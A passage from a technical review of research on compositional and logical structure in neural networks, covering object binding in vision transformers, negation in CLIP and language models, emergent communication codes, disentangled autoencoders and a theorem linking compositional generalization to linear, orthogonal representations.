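Logic-like structure requires "and" as well as negation. To represent "and", a vision network first needs binding, which means representing which colour goes with which shape. A vision transformer can keep the colour and shape found in one patch together, but most objects cover many patches, so it also needs some record of which patches belong to the same object.

In *Does Object Binding Naturally Emerge in Large Pretrained Vision Transformers?*, Li, Salehi and colleagues (2025) trained probes to judge from two patch vectors whether the patches show the same object. A probe that multiplies numbers from one vector by numbers from the other did much better than one that only adds them. This makes sense because whether two patches belong together depends on how they relate, just as a disc's colour in Othello depended on m × t. On the large version of DINOv2, the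 best probe was right 90.2 percent of the time, compared with 72.6 percent for always answering "different".

Li and colleagues tested whether the network uses this information by taking the part of each patch's representation that the probe relies on and shuffling it among the patches of an image. The score of a system that marks out individual objects from these representations fell from 35.1 to 28.2 percent on a standard measure of overlap, and DINOv2 also did worse at its own training task. Shuffling other parts of the vectors might lower performance too, and Li and colleagues say they have not established a causal link between binding and performance on other tasks.

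Some of the probe's accuracy also comes from distance and category rather than information about individual objects, since patches of the same object tend to be close together and different objects often belong to different categories. In *Emergent Object Binding Has a Finite Spatial Horizon* (Singal, 2026), the probability that a probe joined two patches of one object was about 0.74 when they were fewer than three patches apart, but only 0.52 to 0.58 at 15 to 22 patches, for objects of every size. Probes were also 12 to 13 points worse at separating two objects of the same category than two of different categories.

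Sabri and colleagues (2026), in *Objects as Addresses*, removed both shortcuts. They compared only patches from objects of one category in one photograph, such as two zebras, and matched the pairs so that distance and direction gave nothing away. A score of 0.5 is then chance and 1 is perfect. Comparing patch vectors directly gave between 0.56 and 0.61 on a large set of photographs. The attention heads separated the animals better. The table sets the best result from inside the heads beside the probe accuracies of Li and colleagues, who used larger versions of the networks:

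| Network | What it learned from | Same-object probe | Same-individual score in attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | Images | 90.2% | 0.74 |
| MAE | Images, by filling in hidden patches | 76.3% | 0.77 |
| Supervised transformer | Images with category labels | 84.2% | 0.63 |
| CLIP | Images with captions | 82.9% | 0.75 |
| Chance or constant answer | | 72.6% | 0.50 |

MAE ranks last in one column and first in the other, so whether a network appears to bind depends heavily on where researchers look. Neither column suggests that a network needs captions to bind.

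Sabri and colleagues also worked out how the heads do it. Each patch produces a query, which the head compares with a key from every other patch to determine where the patch takes information from. Patches on one zebra tend to take it from the same region of the image, even when one shows the head and another a leg. When the researchers pasted identical copies of a zebra into a scene, each copy had its own region, which moved when they moved the copy. When they edited the query of a patch on one person to match another person's region, the head's attention switched to the other person. Later heads still attended more to the original person, so the edit changed one head's attention but not how the rest of the network grouped the patches.

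These experiments are about which patches go together, but Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Formalizing the Binding Problem*, asked which colours go with which shapes. They used images with 18 objects drawn from 8 colours and 8 shapes, and measured how much a probe could recover from DINOv2 of the 39.9 bits needed to specify which of the 64 possible objects were present. The probe recovered 92.2 percent of this information from the full set of patches. The best probe recovered only 48.5 percent from the single vector in which DINOv2 summarizes the whole image, so a system that uses only that vector loses about half of the information about which colours and shapes go together.

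The information that remains in the summary is fairly regular. One probe scored "red circle" by multiplying a "red" reading of the vector by a "circle" reading, and used the same "red" weights for every red object. It recovered 15.5 bits, while a probe of the same type with separate weights for each object recovered 17.9. This looks like the tensor product representation, but the probe's training included every colour with every shape, so the experiment does not show that the weights work for a new pair.

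Captions also made little difference here. In a comparison using simpler image summaries, CLIP did somewhat better than DINOv2 on three sets of images and worse on the fourth. Huang and colleagues point out that their probes show what information can be decoded from the network, not whether the network uses it. Binding also provides only part of the function of "and". It lets a representation encode that one thing is both red and round, but it provides no way to join two arbitrary conditions.

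### What labels added

Before researchers had networks like DINOv2, they looked for logic in vision networks trained on category labels. In 2020 Jesse Mu and Jacob Andreas described each neuron in a scene classifier with the logical formula that best matched where it was active, such as "water and not blue". The "and" and "not" come from the set of formulas the researchers searched. A neuron that responds to green and brown water would get the same description without computing "not blue". At best such a neuron is another case of claim (b).

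In *LaSO*, Alfassy, Karlinsky and colleagues (2019) came closer to operators by trying to compute the vector of an imaginary photograph from the vectors of two real ones. If the first shows a dog and a person and the second shows a dog and a car, the union should show all three, the intersection only a dog, and the first minus the second only a person. Simple arithmetic might achieve this if each number in the vector measures the evidence for particular content. Taking the larger of each pair of numbers would give the union, and taking the smaller would give the intersection. Subtracting the second vector from the first and replacing negative results with 0 would remove the second photograph's contents from the first.

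They compared these formulas with small networks trained for each operation, and tested the trained networks again on 16 categories left out of training. A classifier judged the contents of the resulting vectors, and the scores are average precision, where 100 is perfect:

| Operation | Formula | Trained network | Trained network, new categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Union | 76.5 | 80 | 61 |
| Intersection | 74.7 | 77 | 48 |
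| Subtraction | 29.0 | 43 | 14 |
| Unaltered photographs, for comparison | | 75 | 79 |

The formulas for union and intersection do about as well as real photographs, without any training for the operation. However, the vectors come from a network that had learned to detect these categories, so one would expect its numbers to track them separately. Subtraction, the operation that involves "not", is the weakest in every column. One likely reason is that categories share some numbers, so subtracting the dog also removes part of the person.

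The operations also apply to the contents of pictures, which changes their logical meaning. If one photograph shows a person and another shows a car, the union of their contents fits the description "a person and a car", so union corresponds to "and". Subtraction needs a photograph to subtract from, so Alfassy and colleagues had no vector for "no dog" by itself.

### Captions with "no" in them

CLIP is the natural comparison with DINOv2 because it learned from captions that sometimes contain "no" and "not". It has one encoder for images and another for text, and training brings each image's vector close to its caption's vector. If exposure to these words were enough to produce the corresponding logical operators, CLIP should have them.

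In *Vision-Language Models Do Not Understand Negation*, Alhamoud, Alshammari and colleagues (2025) gave CLIP an image and four captions to choose from. On one set of photographs, it was right 82 percent of the time when the correct caption named something present. When the correct caption said that something was absent, it was right 3 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent expected from guessing. A model that ignores "not" would get this result. It would match a picture of a dog to the false caption "this image does not include a dog" rather than the true caption "this image does not include a cat", because the false one mentions a dog.

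Larger versions of CLIP did no better. *Omni-NegCLIP* (2026) reports that standard CLIP models do poorly both with captions that wrongly deny something visible and with captions that correctly say something is absent. *NegVQA* (2025) found significant weaknesses with negation in 20 models that answer questions about images, though its results predate the current generation of models.

CLIP's training task explains much of this. Captions rarely mention what a picture lacks, and CLIP hardly ever has to choose between "a dog on the grass" and "a dog not on the grass" for the same picture, so recognizing the nouns is nearly always enough. When Alhamoud and colleagues continued CLIP's training on tens of millions of captions with negations, its score on their main set of questions rose from 39 to 54 percent. The same training with ordinary captions lowered it to 35 percent. CLIP therefore made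 better use of negation once the task required it, but it still got almost half the questions wrong.

The word does leave a trace inside CLIP. *Not Just What's There* (2026) shows that CLIP puts a sentence and its negation close together but not in the same place. Sammani, Chamiti and colleagues (2026), in *When Negation Is a Geometry Problem in Vision-Language Models*, trained a linear classifier to tell 4,000 captions from their negated versions, using vectors from inside the text encoder. By the fourth layer it was right at least 99 percent of the time. They then took the direction w that separates the two groups, scaled to length 1, and pushed the vector h of each negated search query towards it at every layer:

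h becomes (1 − α)h + α‖h‖w,

where ‖h‖ is the length of h and α sets the strength of the push. The first image that CLIP retrieved was then acceptable for 54 percent of simple queries, up from 45 percent. That slightly beats a version of CLIP retrained on millions of negated captions. Another model judged the images, because the usual scoring accepts only one image per query even when several fit.

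Moving a query's vector towards w is useful, but it does not work as a negation operator, because doing it twice moves the vector further in the same direction instead of undoing the first move. The direction is also the same for every query, so "a shopping cart but no cashier" and "a cashier but no shopping cart" both move towards w. If α were 1, all negated queries would end up as the same vector, apart from its length. Sammani and colleagues found a marker for the presence of a negation, and the rest of the vector has to represent what is missing.

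Any model of this design may also be limited because it scores an image and a caption by comparing just two vectors. *On the Potential of CLIP for Compositional Logical Reasoning* (2023) proves that no model fitting its definition of "CLIP-like" can handle plain descriptions, "not", "or" and "and" all correctly. *Is CLIP ideal?* (2025) sets out similar requirements for binding and negation.

The compositional code for the four coloured shapes shows how such a conflict can arise. Suppose a caption matches an image when the dot product of their vectors is positive and doesn't match when it is negative. "Red" can be (1, 0), and "not red" is then (−1, 0), so negation only requires flipping the sign. "Red and circle" needs a negative product with both the red square, (1, −1), and the blue circle, (−1, 1). But these two vectors are opposites, so any caption with a negative product with one has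 a positive product with the other, unless both products are zero. "Red or circle" needs a positive product with both, which is impossible for the same reason.

Searching by rank makes the problem less visible. The caption vector (1, 1) ranks the red circle first, as "and" requires, and the blue square last, as "or" requires, so the same vector has to represent both "and" and "or". The holistic code avoids this conflict because (1, −1, −1, −1) accepts only the red circle, but it needs a separate number for every kind of object. The additive structure that makes a code compositional for attributes therefore interferes with representing "and" and "or" here.

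Captions do not seem to make attributes much more regular either, since DINO networks and CLIP have similar linear factorization. Captions gave CLIP a word for negation and a marker for that word, but not a dependable way to apply it to what an image shows.

### "Not" in a language model

Learning to use "not" is much more useful for language models, because it changes which words are likely to come next. In *How Language Models Process Negation*, Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested six openly available models on 648 pairs of prompts, such as "An animal that is an amphibian is a" and the same prompt with "not". The models favored the right answer for 92 to 97 percent of the positive prompts, but for only 45 to 58 percent of the negative ones.

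In at least 95 percent of pairs, adding "not" shifted the model's preference towards the right answer, though not always far enough for the model to choose it. Some attention heads in the later layers kept promoting words that go with "amphibian", such as "frog". When Zhou and colleagues disabled attention from a middle or late layer onwards, accuracy on negative prompts rose from 50.5 to 67.8 percent in Llama-3.1-8B and from 45.2 to 65.9 percent in Mistral-7B. Both are small models, so these scores don't indicate how well the leading models would do.

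In both models, early layers copy information about "not" to the position of the word it applies to. As in CLIP, one direction is enough to tell the negated phrases from the others. But the middle layers then use this information. Their output for "not gas" promotes "solid", and for "not in Asia" it promotes "America". Zhou and colleagues found words related to the negated phrase among the most strongly promoted words in more than 80 percent of examples. They also found that the model suppressed words related to the original phrase, such as "Europeans" for "not in Europe", in more than 30 percent.

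These models, trained on text, therefore combine "not" with whatever follows it, and the combination affects the answer. It is less clear whether they have learned "not" as an operator. "Solid" is an alternative to "gas" rather than its complement, because liquids aren't gases either, and a model could have learned such alternatives one at a time from text that contrasts them. A general "not" would have to work for content that the model has never seen negated, and two of them would have to cancel out. Zhou and colleagues tested neither, and their study does not cover "and". The evidence for a single reusable "not" in these language models is in one respect weaker than the evidence from Andreas and Klein's network, which had no text. In that network, one fixed matrix turned messages into their negations, and the decoder acted on the result.

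## Do more compositional networks generalize better?

Researchers usually want a network to encode colour and shape separately so that it can recognize a blue triangle after training only on blue circles and red triangles. They call correct performance on new combinations of familiar parts compositional generalization. If compositional structure makes this possible, networks with higher scores for structure should do better on new combinations. Researchers have tested this prediction many times since 2019, with conflicting results. Nearly all the tests concern lists of attributes, as in claim (a), and none examines whether an operator such as "not" carries over to new content.

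### Good generalization from codes with low scores

Chaabouni and colleagues ran the largest test on invented codes. A sender network described an object with two to four attributes, each with 4 to 100 possible values, and a receiver network had to report every value. The researchers trained the networks on a random 90 percent of the combinations and tested them on the rest. When the number of possible objects was large, the networks were almost perfect on new ones. This held even when the number of training examples stayed fixed, so the variety of the examples mattered, not just the number.

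Compositionality scores predicted much less. The researchers tried 141 combinations of attributes, values, message length and alphabet size. At least one of their three measures correlated significantly with accuracy on new objects in only four of these settings. In one setting, codes with an accuracy above 98 percent had topographic similarities from 0.11 to 0.64 and positional disentanglement (posdis) from 0.02 to 0.72.

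The range of scores is stronger evidence than the lack of significant correlations. Most settings had at most ten runs, and with ten runs a rank correlation has to reach about 0.79 to pass the researchers' 1 percent threshold, so their test would usually have missed a moderate relationship. But one code had a posdis of 0.02 and still worked for 98 percent of new objects, which shows directly that a high score is not necessary for generalization.

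Codes with a high posdis usually generalized well. Of those with a posdis above 0.5, 90 percent reached an accuracy above 80 percent on new objects, compared with 50 percent of codes that scored above 0.5 on bag-of-symbols disentanglement and 11 percent of those that did so on topographic similarity. Chaabouni and colleagues concluded that giving each attribute its own position is sufficient for generalization but not necessary.

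Andreas had found a similar pattern in 100 pairs of networks that communicated about two objects at a time. Pairs whose codes had a lower tree reconstruction error, meaning the codes were more compositional, lost less performance on new combinations (r = 0.50). These pairs also received lower rewards overall (r = 0.57), largely because many of their codes were nearly constant, which gives a low error. Two pairs whose codes had very different errors (4.30 and 2.96) received almost the same reward on new combinations (0.61 and 0.59).

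### The best code depends on the task

In *Emergent Language Generalization and Acquisition Speed are not tied to Compositionality*, Eugene Kharitonov and Marco Baroni wrote the messages by hand, so only the receiver had to learn. Each object had two attributes, each with 31 possible values. The plain code gave each attribute its own symbol. The entangled code sent the difference between the two values and their sum, both starting again from 0 after 30. For example, an object with colour 5 and shape 3 was (5, 3) in the plain code and (2, 8) in the entangled one.

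Receivers trained on four fifths of the objects. Some had to report the two attributes, and others had to report the difference and the sum. These are their accuracies on new objects:

| Code | Report the attributes | Report the difference and sum |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 97% | 6% |
| Entangled | 8–10% | 97% |

On a third task, which required a different mixture of the attributes, accuracy was zero with both codes. The receivers could generalize when each symbol already gave one of the answers, but not when they had to do arithmetic. Kharitonov and Baroni concluded that a compositional code has no special advantage independent of the task, and that researchers' interest in such codes might reflect a human bias.

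Auersperger and Pecina (2022), in *Defending Compositionality in Emergent Languages*, accept the first point but not the second. They argue that the same factors matter repeatedly in the world, which is why languages have a word for "water" and not one for "water and the wind is blowing". This is a good reason to expect the case in the left column of the table to be more common, though that depends on the network's tasks.

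A code with a low posdis can be easy for a network to extend or nearly impossible. The entangled code in the table has a posdis of 0, because neither symbol alone carries any information about either attribute, and receivers could hardly generalize from it when they had to report the attributes. Yet Chaabouni and colleagues found network-invented codes with almost as low a posdis that worked very well for the same kind of task.

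In another of Kharitonov and Baroni's experiments, messages gave the coordinates of a point. Rotating the axes by 45 degrees mixed both coordinates into each symbol but barely affected learning, since a network's last layer can easily undo a rotation. *Neural networks can understand compositional functions that humans do not* (Perkins, 2021) also presents regular codes that networks learn easily and people do not. Perkins suggests that the usual measures of compositionality detect only regularities that people recognize.

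### A harder test

Auersperger and Pecina also objected to the random split of the data. When each attribute has 100 values and training includes 90 percent of the combinations, each value occurs with about 90 of its 100 possible partners. In their split, the value 0 occurred in only three training examples, (0, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 0), and the test used the other 196 pairs that contain it.

Networks with Chaabouni and colleagues' design were correct on 91 percent of ordinary new pairs but on none of the new pairs containing the rare value 0. Auersperger and Pecina's networks, which used a modified attention mechanism, were correct on 98 percent of the ordinary pairs and 42 percent of the pairs with 0. These networks' codes also had higher average posdis (0.71, compared with 0.32) and topographic similarity (0.83, compared with 0.53). No run with low scores on these two measures succeeded on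 pairs with 0, and some runs with high scores also failed. Auersperger and Pecina concluded that compositionality is necessary but not sufficient for good generalization, the reverse of the earlier conclusion.

However, their networks differed from the original ones in design as well as in the codes they invented. When Auersperger and Pecina gave a receiver of the original design regular messages written by hand, it was right on only 44 percent of new pairs with the rare value, while their own receiver was right on all of them. So the original design would often have failed even with a perfect code.

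Networks usually reported the other value correctly and replaced 0 with the same wrong value every time. This pattern also suggests that they had failed to learn what 0 looked like in a position where they had seen it only twice, which is a different problem from failing to combine familiar parts. Auersperger and Pecina acknowledge this objection but point out that people can learn from so few examples.

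### Structure that the measures miss

Conklin and Smith (2023), in *Compositionality with Variation Reliably Emerges in Neural Networks*, argue that the codes were compositional all along but varied in ways that the usual measures penalize. Human languages vary in the same ways, for example through synonyms and free word order, and people still understand new sentences.

Conklin and Smith measure each kind of variation on a scale from 0 to 1. For synonyms, they take one part of a meaning, such as "Ollie" as the subject, and find the message position where the choice of character is most predictable. They divide the entropy of the characters at that position by its maximum. If "Ollie" is always A, the score is 0. If it is A half the time and B half the time, the entropy is 1 bit. The maximum for 26 letters is 4.7 bits, so the score is 0.21.

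Their networks communicated about combinations of a subject, a verb and an object, with 25 options for each. Conklin's thesis gives these averages over 20 runs, along with the scores of two artificial codes:

| Code | Accuracy, similar new cases | Accuracy, harder new cases | Average variation | Posdis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small networks | 97.5% | 72.9% | 0.50 | 0.24 |
| Medium networks | 97.7% | 82.1% | 0.56 | 0.19 |
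| Large networks | 97.5% | 81.3% | 0.69 | 0.08 |
| Perfectly regular code | | | 0.03 | 1.00 |
| Random code | | | 0.99 | 0.00 |

The large networks' codes look almost random when measured by posdis, but about a third of the way from random to regular when measured by variation. Early in training, more regular codes generalized better, but this relationship disappeared as the codes became regular enough for the task. That could explain the missing correlations in the earlier study, which examined only networks that had finished learning.

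*Learning and communication pressures in neural networks* (2024), a review, accepts this explanation and concludes that compositional structure helps networks generalize. But the argument is partly circular because Conklin and Smith treat successful generalization as the sign that a code is compositional, so their results cannot show that compositional codes generalize better. The smallest networks also had the most regular codes and the lowest accuracy on the harder cases, although the uncertainty ranges overlap slightly.

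A three-symbol code that Chaabouni and colleagues examined gives independent support for the idea of hidden regularity. Its third symbol mostly identified the first attribute, and its second symbol mostly identified the second. The first symbol gave the receiver almost no information by itself, but when it was combined with either of the others, accuracy on that other symbol's attribute rose to 100 percent. The networks used only 96 and 98 different symbols in the two main positions for each attribute's 100 values, so some symbols were ambiguous, and the first symbol resolved the ambiguity. People use context in the same way to decide whether "bank" means a business or the side of a river.

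This code had a posdis of 0.70, so it was already one of the more regular ones. But ordinary ambiguity does not account for the code with a posdis of 0.05, in which single symbols gave the receiver very little information. That code may follow a rule that involves several symbols at once.

### New receivers

The evidence that compositional codes help is clearer when a new network has to learn an existing code. Chaabouni and colleagues took senders from pairs that already generalized well, stopped training them, and paired each with new receivers. Among receivers of the original design, posdis, a measure of compositionality, correlated with learning speed at 0.87 and with accuracy on new objects at 0.80. Among receivers of a simpler design, the correlations were 0.35 and 0.50.

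The same scores had hardly predicted how well the original pairs generalized. A likely reason is that the original sender and receiver trained together, so the sender could settle on any code its partner could extend. A new receiver cannot influence the code in this way.

This advantage also depends on the task. In Kharitonov and Baroni's experiment, when one type of receiver had to report the attributes, it needed about 5 passes through the training data to learn the plain code and 20 to learn the entangled one. The figures were reversed when it had to report the difference and the sum.

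### Modules that see only their own instructions

The codes in these experiments list attributes. In *What You Can't See Is Still What You Learn*, Marincat (2026) studied messages that carry the intermediate results of a calculation. Marincat preregistered the analysis and trained sixty small systems, each a chain of four modules that passed vectors to one another. The first module received a starting number and the others received operations. Numbers wrapped around to 0 after 16, so if the starting number is 2 and the operations are 5x + 6, 5x + 6 and 3x + 12, the results are 16, 1 and 15. Training scored only the final answer.

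In two groups of twelve systems, each module could read only its own instruction and the incoming vector. Both groups had a median accuracy of 100 percent on new sequences of three familiar operations. In two other groups, every module could read all the instructions, and their median accuracies were 8 and 14 percent. Fifteen of those 24 systems had memorized the training sequences.

Marincat then swapped the vectors passed between modules. In the example, the vector for the intermediate result 1 can be replaced with a vector for 4 from a different calculation. The last operation should then give 3 × 4 + 12, which wraps around to 7, instead of 15. In all 18 restricted systems examined, every swap changed the answer as predicted. In a sample of six systems that could read everything, swaps did so a median of 10 percent of the time. The restricted modules had learned a code for numbers that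 worked regardless of how each number had been calculated.

This is a causal test of the code, and the difference in generalization is very large. But Marincat varied what the modules could read, not how compositional their messages were, so the reusable code may be a result of the restriction and not the cause of the better generalization. The swaps also used only cases the system had originally answered correctly.

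In a fifth group, irrelevant text replaced the other modules' instructions, and seven of the twelve systems generalized well. This fits the idea that seeing the whole calculation encourages memorization, but the planned comparisons were inconclusive. Marincat also reports that results became available before all sixty systems had finished training, contrary to the plan. All the modules ran on a small language model with fixed weights, so the study is not evidence about learning without language.

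### Disentangled autoencoders

Autoencoders with higher disentanglement scores should do better on new combinations if more compositional networks generalize better. Milton Montero and colleagues tested this in 2021 and 2022 by leaving selected combinations out of training and checking whether networks could rebuild or generate the missing images. Liang, Qian and colleagues summarize the results in *Compositional Generalization via Forced Rendering of Disentangled Latents* (2025), saying that the ability to produce new combinations could be largely independent of disentanglement.

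When an autoencoder fails to rebuild an image, the fault may lie in the encoder or the decoder. Xu, Niethammer and Raffel (2022), in *Compositional Generalization in Unsupervised Compositional Representation Learning*, tested the encoder alone. They trained autoencoders on a tenth of the images in a collection and then froze the weights. They used a few labelled images from the same tenth to train a linear model to read each attribute from the representation, and tested that model on the remaining images, all of which showed new combinations of attributes.

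Disentanglement scores did not predict how well a model generalized. Increasing the pressure towards disentanglement made the results worse, possibly because the stronger penalty in a beta-VAE also removes information. The layers just before or after the compressed vector often gave better results than the vector itself, even though the training pressure applied to the vector. Autoencoders that compressed each image into a string of symbols generalized better than the disentangled ones. The main results were similar when a more flexible model replaced the linear one.

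Yang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Vector-based Representation is the Key*, argue that the problem is the use of a single number for each factor. They compared two versions of four methods, one with a single number for each factor and one with a whole vector, and tested them in the same way with 500 labelled images. Three of the methods originally used single numbers, while the fourth, VCT, already used vectors, so they made a single-number version of it for comparison. These are the averages on a collection of simple 3D scenes, where DCI is one of the standard disentanglement scores:

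| Method | DCI, single numbers | DCI, vectors | Accuracy, single numbers | Accuracy, vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FactorVAE | 0.44 | 0.55 | 39% | 96% |
| β-TCVAE | 0.65 | 0.31 | 47% | 98% |
| SAE | 0.87 | 0.63 | 90% | 98% |
| VCT | 0.86 | 0.85 | 58% | 80% |

SAE here is a type of autoencoder with a structured decoder, not a sparse autoencoder. Vectors improved accuracy in every case, and VCT shows that a network can be well disentangled and also generalize fairly well. But the improvement did not come from disentanglement, since with β-TCVAE the disentanglement score fell by half while accuracy doubled. A vector gives the simple model more numbers to use, which may also be why Xu and colleagues got better results from the neighbouring layers.

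The answer also depends on which methods in the table are compared. Methods with higher disentanglement scores generally have higher accuracy among the single-number versions, but the most disentangled of the vector versions has the lowest accuracy in its group. Yang and colleagues report a positive relationship between disentanglement and accuracy for vector-based methods, except when the simple model had to predict each factor as a quantity.

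### An unseen letter in fifth place

In *Disentanglement and Compositionality of Letter Identity and Letter Position*, Bianchi, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) tested whether autoencoders can put a familiar letter in a new position. They trained beta-VAEs on images of all the one- to five-letter words made from A and B, except those with a certain letter in a certain position. If they left out every word with B in fifth position, for example, the training images still included B in the other four.

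The networks could usually rebuild words at a new location in the image, but they did badly when a letter appeared in a new position within a word. When B had never occurred in the fifth position, they tended to draw an A there. Disentanglement did not correlate significantly with accuracy on this test (correlation = 0.13, p = 0.26).

This result is weak evidence about what a well-disentangled network would do, because none of the networks separated letters from their positions well. The test is also demanding, because if every five-letter word in training ends in A, the network doesn't need to record the fifth letter. To handle a B there, it would need a representation of B that works in every position, much as Othello-GPT would need a shared representation of "mine" for every square.

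### How a decoder fails with perfect input

Liang and colleagues trained a decoder without an encoder. They gave it the horizontal and vertical coordinates of a point in separate units, so the input was perfectly disentangled, and trained it to draw a blurred dot there. They left out all points in a large square in the middle of the image, but training still included every horizontal and every vertical coordinate in other combinations. When given coordinates inside the square, the decoder drew several dots in the wrong places.

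A three-by-three grid shows why. Suppose training includes a dot in every cell except the centre, and the decoder is then given the coordinates column 2, row 2. The training images for column 2 have a dot at the top or bottom, and those for row 2 have a dot at the left or right. If the decoder adds up what it has learned for each coordinate, it draws four faint dots around an empty centre.

Liang and colleagues found that their decoder did roughly this. Its output for a new point resembled the sum of two outputs, one for the horizontal coordinate with an average vertical one, and one for the reverse. They also compared the images it drew with a simple formula. Let a be 1 if two points share a column and 0 otherwise, and let b be the same for rows. The similarities between images approximately followed

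a + b − ab,

which is 1 if either coordinate matches, and so corresponds to "or". Drawing a dot in the right place requires ab, which is 1 only if both match. The decoder had the right parts but combined them with the wrong operation.

Each layer of the decoder mixed the two coordinates further as it turned a few numbers into a larger pattern. Training rewards the decoder only for drawing the right pixels for the points it has seen, so nothing requires later layers to keep the coordinates separate. A linear formula recovered the coordinates less well from deeper layers, and the representation became especially distorted in the region left out of training.

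Liang and colleagues found two ways to prevent this. One was to add images of a single vertical or horizontal stripe, which show which pixels each coordinate refers to. After training on stripes alone, the decoder responded to a new pair of coordinates by drawing both stripes, forming a plus sign. When training also included some dots from outside the missing region, it learned to keep only the crossing point. This is like the addition followed by a threshold that produced "and" in the communication games, because the crossing point is the only place where the two stripes add together.

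The stripes also reduced the amount of data needed. For images N pixels wide, the number of training images needed to reach 90 percent accuracy grew roughly as N³ with dots alone and as N with stripes and dots. Doubling the width therefore required about eight times as many images with dots alone and twice as many with both.

The other solution built the separation into the decoder. Each coordinate value got its own image-sized grid of weights, and a penalty favoured simple patterns in these grids. Stripes then appeared without any stripe images in training. Both solutions require a designer who knows the factors in advance, and Liang and colleagues tested them only on this simple task.

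### Why the results differ

The decoder's failure can explain why Montero and colleagues found so little benefit from disentanglement, since their networks had to produce images, but it cannot explain the results of Xu and colleagues, whose test did not use the decoder. In that test, either the encoder represented new combinations badly or the simple model could not use those representations. These studies therefore do not all measure the same ability, even though each reports a relationship between disentanglement and generalization.

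The studies also differ in how much training revealed about the combinations in the test:

| Study | What training included | Result on new combinations |
|---|---|---|
| Chaabouni and colleagues | Each value with about 90 of 100 partners, in the largest worlds | Often above 98%, even with low scores |
| Kharitonov and Baroni | Each value with about 25 of 31 partners | 97% with the plain code, 8–10% with the entangled one, when reporting attributes |
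| Yang and colleagues | A tenth of all combinations of six or seven factors | 39–98%, depending on the method and images |
| Auersperger and Pecina | The rare value with 2 of 100 partners in each position | 0% or 42%, depending on the design |
| Bianchi and colleagues | One of two letters in the tested position | Frequent errors |
| Liang and colleagues | Every coordinate, but no points in a large square | Several misplaced dots |

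A random tenth of all combinations can cover simpler combinations very well. One of the collections that Xu and colleagues and Yang and colleagues used has 1,036,800 images that vary in seven factors, including six colours and six shapes. A random tenth contains about 2,900 images of each colour with each shape. A new combination in this test is therefore a new set of seven values in which every pair of values has already appeared in training.

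*Scaling can lead to compositional generalization* (Redhardt, Akram and Schug, 2025) found that ordinary networks can generalize to new combinations if they are large enough and have enough data, provided that training covers the range of tasks well. With such broad coverage, a network can do well with many different codes, as long as similar inputs lead to similar outputs, so a compositionality score predicts little about how well the network generalizes. With sparse coverage, the network has to rely more on reusing parts, so a regular code should matter more. Auersperger and Pecina's results fit this, but the decoder in Liang and colleagues' study failed even with a perfectly regular input.

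Kharitonov and Baroni's method would allow a more direct test. A researcher could write one regular and one irregular code by hand, train the same type of receiver on each, and gradually reduce how many other values each value appears with. If regular structure matters mainly when training covers few combinations, the gap between the two codes should widen as that number falls. None of these studies made that comparison.

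## Does generalization to new combinations require compositional structure?

A network that generalizes well but gets a low compositionality score may still have compositional structure that the score misses. A proof can avoid this problem by assuming successful generalization and deriving what the representations must be like. Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2026), in *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models*, proved such a theorem for networks with linear readouts. A linear readout determines an attribute, such as colour, by comparing a weighted sum of the representation's numbers with a threshold.

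### Three requirements

Suppose images vary in k attributes, each with two possible values. An encoder with fixed weights gives every combination of values a vector, and a researcher trains one readout for each attribute on some of the combinations. Uselis and colleagues set three requirements:

- Divisibility means that the readouts leave room for every combination. Some vector must count as both blue and square, for example.
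- Transferability means that the readouts are right about every combination, whichever permitted set the researcher used for training.
- Stability means that readouts trained on different permitted sets give every image the same probabilities.

The theorem assumes that the readouts are trained by gradient descent (adjusting weights in small steps) with the usual classification loss. The training set can be either any choice of just over half the combinations, or a single combination plus the k combinations that differ from it in one attribute. Ten attributes give 1,024 combinations, so the first kind of set contains 513 and the second 11.

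If all three requirements hold, the representations must have exact linear factorization, so each is the sum of one vector for each attribute value present. The vectors must also satisfy

(blue − red) · (square − circle) = 0,

and likewise for every other pair of attributes. In other words, changing the colour and changing the shape move the representation in perpendicular directions.

The proof uses the known fact that when a linear readout can separate two groups of points, gradient descent moves its boundary to the middle of the widest possible gap, at right angles to the shortest line between the groups. If the blue circle is the only blue object in training, it must lie exactly at the edge of the gap. Each of the other objects is the only one of its color in some other training set, and stability requires every training set to produce the same readout. Both blue objects therefore lie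 at one edge and both red objects at the other.

Uselis and colleagues then show that the shortest line joins two objects that differ only in colour. The step from red to blue is therefore the same for circles and squares, which makes the code additive. Changing the shape doesn't change the colour readout's score, so the step from circle to square is perpendicular to the step from red to blue.

Conversely, if representations are additive and the steps are perpendicular, training on any permitted set produces the same correct readouts. A single pair of objects that differ only in colour is enough to determine the colour readout, and every permitted set contains such a pair for each attribute.

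Divisibility also limits how short a representation can be. Encoding k attributes takes at least k numbers. For example, three lines divide a plane into at most seven regions, so two numbers cannot separate the eight combinations of three two-valued attributes. The minimum does not rise with the number of values per attribute, because one number can record any of 100 sizes, unless each readout must give one fixed score for a match and another for a mismatch. With that requirement, ten attributes with 100 values each need at least 991 numbers instead of 10.

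### Four points in a plane

The four coloured shapes show why the steps have to be perpendicular. If the red circle is at (0, 0), the blue circle at (1, 0), the red square at (0, 1) and the blue square at (1, 1), training on the first three puts the colour boundary at x = ½, halfway between the red and blue circles, and the shape boundary at y = ½. The blue square is beyond both boundaries, so the readouts classify it correctly.

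Now change the step from circle to square from (0, 1) to (−1, 1). The red square moves to (−1, 1) and the blue square to (0, 1). The code is still perfectly additive, but the result now depends on which object the researcher leaves out of training:

| Object left out | Colour boundary | Shape boundary | Result for that object |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blue square, (0, 1) | x = ½ | y − x = 1 | Wrong colour, on the boundary for shape |
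| Red circle, (0, 0) | x = −½ | y − x = 0 | Wrong colour, on the boundary for shape |
| Blue circle, (1, 0) | x + y = ½ | y = ½ | Both correct |
| Red square, (−1, 1) | x + y = ½ | y = ½ | Both correct |

The boundaries in the last two rows classify all four objects correctly, but training finds such boundaries from only two of the four sets. A researcher who left out the red square would see perfect generalization even though the code does not meet the theorem's conditions.

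The holistic code, which gives each object its own slot, fails on all four sets. After training on the other three objects, the readouts classify the blue square as a red circle. They get the color wrong because the blue square's vector is closer to the midpoint of the two red objects (1.22) than to the blue circle's vector (1.41). They get the shape wrong because it is also closer to the midpoint of the two circles (1.22) than to the red square's vector (1.41). Yet readouts trained on all four objects would make no mistakes, so decoding an attribute from familiar combinations is a much weaker test than decoding it from new ones.

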